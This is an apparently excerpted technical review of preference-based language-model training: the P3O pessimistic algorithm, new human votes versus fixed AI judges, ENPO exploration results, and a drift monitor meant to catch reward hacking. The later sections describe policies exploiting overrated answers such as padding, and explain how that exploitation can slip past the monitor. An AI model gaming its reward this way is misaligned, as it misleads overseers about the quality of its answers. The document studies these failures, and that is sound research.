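The proof compares π̂ with π°, the policy that would be the equilibrium among covered policies if we knew P\*. Since 𝒫 contains P\*, the true win rate of π̂ is at least its worst-case win rate. That worst case is at least as good as the worst case for π°, because π̂ was chosen to maximise it. Under P\*, π° wins at least half the time against any covered opponent. Under another model in 𝒫 it can do worse only by the amount that the model and P\* disagree, and the coverage condition limits this amount to

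√(C × average squared disagreement on the data)

Squaring a difference between two probabilities never makes it larger, so this is at most √(Cε). Gupta and colleagues use a longer argument, which adds the unnecessary factor of 2.

The guarantee is still weak unless ε is very small. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the published bound guarantees a win rate of only 10 percent, and the version without the factor of 2 guarantees 30 percent. In the carpet example, if the votes determine the preference between a and b exactly, ε is 0 and no policy that answers only a or b can beat π̂. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent that answers h, which would beat π̂ if people actually preferred h.

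### How P3O approximates the game

Nobody can list every preference model in 𝒫 or every covered policy, so P3O, the practical algorithm, replaces both sets with penalties. It starts with P̂ as its preference model and repeats these steps:

1. Choose an opponent by blending a moving average of past policies with the data policy. A setting α gives the weight of the data policy.
2. Let the current policy and the opponent write responses, and compare them using the current preference model p.
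3. Update the policy to raise its win rate under p, with the usual KL penalty for leaving the reference policy.
4. Update p to lower the current policy's win rate, with a penalty of strength λ for departing from P̂ on pairs like those in the data.
5. Move the average of past policies slightly towards the current policy.

Step 4 distinguishes P3O from ordinary self-play. Suppose the penalty on p uses responses from the usual reference policy, which rarely gives h. Suppose also that the current policy has begun to answer h half the time, while the average of past policies still answers a. If λ is 10 and p can set each pair's probability separately, fully carrying out step 4 lowers the probability that h beats a from 55 to 10 percent. The penalty does little to prevent this because only 1 percent of the data pairs compare a with h. The same pressure on the well-tested comparison of a with b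 would lower the probability that a wins only from 70 to 68 percent.

This procedure uses several approximations to the theorem. It replaces the restriction on the opponent with a KL penalty, which discourages poorly covered responses but still permits them, and it replaces the set 𝒫 with the penalty on p. The best opponent has an exact formula, but using it requires the logarithm of an average over responses, and estimates of that logarithm from a small batch are biased. Gupta and colleagues therefore use the moving average as the opponent. The policy then maximises an upper bound on the true objective, and raising the bound might not raise the objective.

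When α is 0, as in the language-model experiments, pessimism acts while the policy is moving away from its past and fades if training settles down. If the policy stopped changing, the moving average would catch up with it. A policy wins exactly half the time against an identical opponent under any p, so lowering individual estimates would no longer reduce its win rate. The penalty would then pull p back towards P̂, and h would look attractive again. P3O's summaries kept a normal length in the experiments, however, so pessimism can last through a real training run.

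A positive α would keep some pressure on p, because the opponent would always differ from the policy. Gupta and colleagues left α at 0 because their reference and data policies were similar, which they say makes it irrelevant. This is true in the exact game, where α blends those two policies, but in the practical version it blends the data policy with the moving average, which differ once training is under way.

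### Good answers that pessimism misses

P3O can't distinguish a rare bad answer that P̂ overrates from a rare good answer that P̂ rates correctly. The rare answer g from the discussion of KL penalties is a good one, since 55 percent of people actually prefer it to a. If g replaces h, step 4 lowers g's estimated chance of being preferred to a from 55 to 10 percent, just as it did for h.

Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off in small games with three possible responses, one of them rarely sampled. They drew 500 comparisons per game and searched a grid of 1,331 policies for each player. The restricted pessimistic policy did well when the rare response was bad, especially when it almost never appeared in the data. When the rare response was good, ordinary Nash learning could do better, because even a little data might be enough to show that it was good.

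They call the restricted policy a "safe default", since developers usually don't know which case they face. Their measure favours that policy slightly, though, because it records a policy's worst win rate only against responses that the data cover. This leaves out opponents that give good but rare responses.

### Fresh votes from people

Developers can also collect new votes on the responses that the policy has started to write. If P̂ prefers h only because nobody has compared it with a, ten votes between the two will almost certainly correct the error. If 90 percent of people prefer a, at least six of the ten voters will choose it more than 99 percent of the time. Once the preference model learns from these votes, h is no longer the equilibrium.

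How much new votes help depends on which pairs people see. With a weak KL penalty, the trained policy in the carpet example gives h 99.8 percent of the time. If developers collect 1,000 votes on pairs of its own responses, about 996 will compare h with itself. If they instead pair its responses with the reference policy's, about 494 votes will compare h with a and about 494 will compare h with b.

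If P̂ overrates ten kinds of answer, the policy can move to another once h is corrected, so developers may need a new round of votes for each. New votes also won't remove a bias that the raters share, such as a habit of skimming.

A fixed AI judge has the same limitation. If the judge wrongly gives h a 55 percent chance against a, asking it 1,000 times produces about 550 votes for h, and a preference model trained on those votes learns the error more precisely. A better judge than P̂ can correct some of P̂'s mistakes, but the new preference model will still learn that judge's errors.

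This difference is easy to miss because papers often call training "online" when the policy generates new responses each round, even if the judge never changes. Wu, Huang and colleagues, for example, call their training online RLHF but use a fixed reward model to avoid the cost of human votes.

### Finding the pairs worth asking about

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that even perfect feedback can fail if the policy never writes the responses that matter. In their theory, each query returns a vote drawn from P\*. They construct a game in which INPO, with n samples per round and a KL penalty of strength β, stays at least a fixed distance from equilibrium for T rounds. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

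4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β))

INPO can therefore fail at least half the time at β = 0.01, even after nine billion samples. The game is a worst case, but the cause of the failure is general. INPO compares only responses that its current policy already tends to generate, so it may never sample a rare response that would beat that policy.

The ENPO method adds an explorer, a second policy that supplies one response in each new pair. After each update, ENPO looks for an explorer whose responses could reveal a large disagreement between the current policy and some alternative that past comparisons have done little to rule out. Another term in the training loss keeps each policy close to the previous one.

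Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. However, the version in the theorem requires t²(t + 1) comparisons in round t, or about a million in round 100, which is more than people could realistically supply. Nan and colleagues leave reducing this number to future work.

Their experiments used a fixed reward model for feedback and a simpler algorithm, DENPO, which approximates the explorer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with different step sizes:

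| Step size | INPO, AlpacaEval | DENPO, AlpacaEval | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 2 times | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 4 times | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 8 times | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The untrained model scored 28.6 percent on AlpacaEval and 36.4 percent on Arena-Hard. DENPO has no advantage at the default step size, but it remains stable with large steps, where INPO ends up worse than the untrained model. The runs with the two largest step sizes also used a weaker KL penalty. Because DENPO adds both an explorer and a term that stabilises training, it's unclear from these scores how much exploration contributed.

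They also can't show whether exploration corrects a judge's errors, because the reward model never changed. In the carpet example, finding h early is useful if people then vote on it, but with a fixed P̂ it only leads the policy to h sooner.

### Watching for one-sided training

Umer and colleagues try to detect reward hacking from the preference model's scores. Their method, general preference reinforcement learning (GPRL), uses a frozen model that compares responses along three dimensions, which they interpret roughly as helpfulness versus verbosity, accuracy versus fluency, and safety versus directness. For each prompt, GPRL compares eight responses with one another, rescales the scores so that each dimension has the same spread, and takes their weighted sum.

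They argue that this discourages a policy from exploiting one dimension while getting worse on the others. Write A for a balanced policy's rescaled scores, A' for an exploiting policy's scores, and w for the weights. Their Proposition 2 says that the exploiting policy gets a lower total if

sum over the other dimensions of w × (A − A') > w × (A' − A) on the exploited dimension

Rearranging the inequality gives (sum of w × A) > (sum of w × A'), which is the conclusion. The proposition therefore shows only that the exploiting policy has a lower total when its losses outweigh its gain. With equal weights, a policy that gains 1.5 on one dimension and loses 0.5 on each of the other two still has a higher total.

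Umer and colleagues say that a single reward score, by contrast, always favours the exploiting policy, but they assume that the score already ranks that policy higher. A single score equal to the same weighted sum would reject the exploiting policy under the same condition.

During training, the drift monitor measures how much the responses differ on each dimension and calculates each dimension's share of the total variation. Suppose the shares start at one third each and change to 80, 10 and 10 percent. The KL divergence of the new shares from the original ones is 0.46. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, a controller reduces the weight of the dominant dimension and strengthens the KL penalty. At full strength, one correction would multiply the three weights by about 0.18, 1.41 and 1.41.

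In long training runs with an 8-billion-parameter preference model and GPT-4 Turbo as a separate judge, the controller raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.7 points after three passes through the data and by 8.7 after five. With the controller, the policy stayed within about half a point of its peak, whereas without it the policy got worse. Some of the benefit may come from the stronger KL penalty. Setting the threshold very low gave worse results than using no controller, because it also prevented useful changes.

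The monitor detects changes in the pattern of scores, which needn't correspond to errors. If the frozen model overrates padded answers equally on all three dimensions, the shares stay the same and the monitor misses the error. The controller can also respond in the wrong direction. Once every response is equally padded, padding no longer distinguishes them, so the share of the dimension that measures it falls. The controller then increases that dimension's weight, although it also strengthens the KL penalty. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that if the preference model is biased, their rescaling will "faithfully amplify" the bias.
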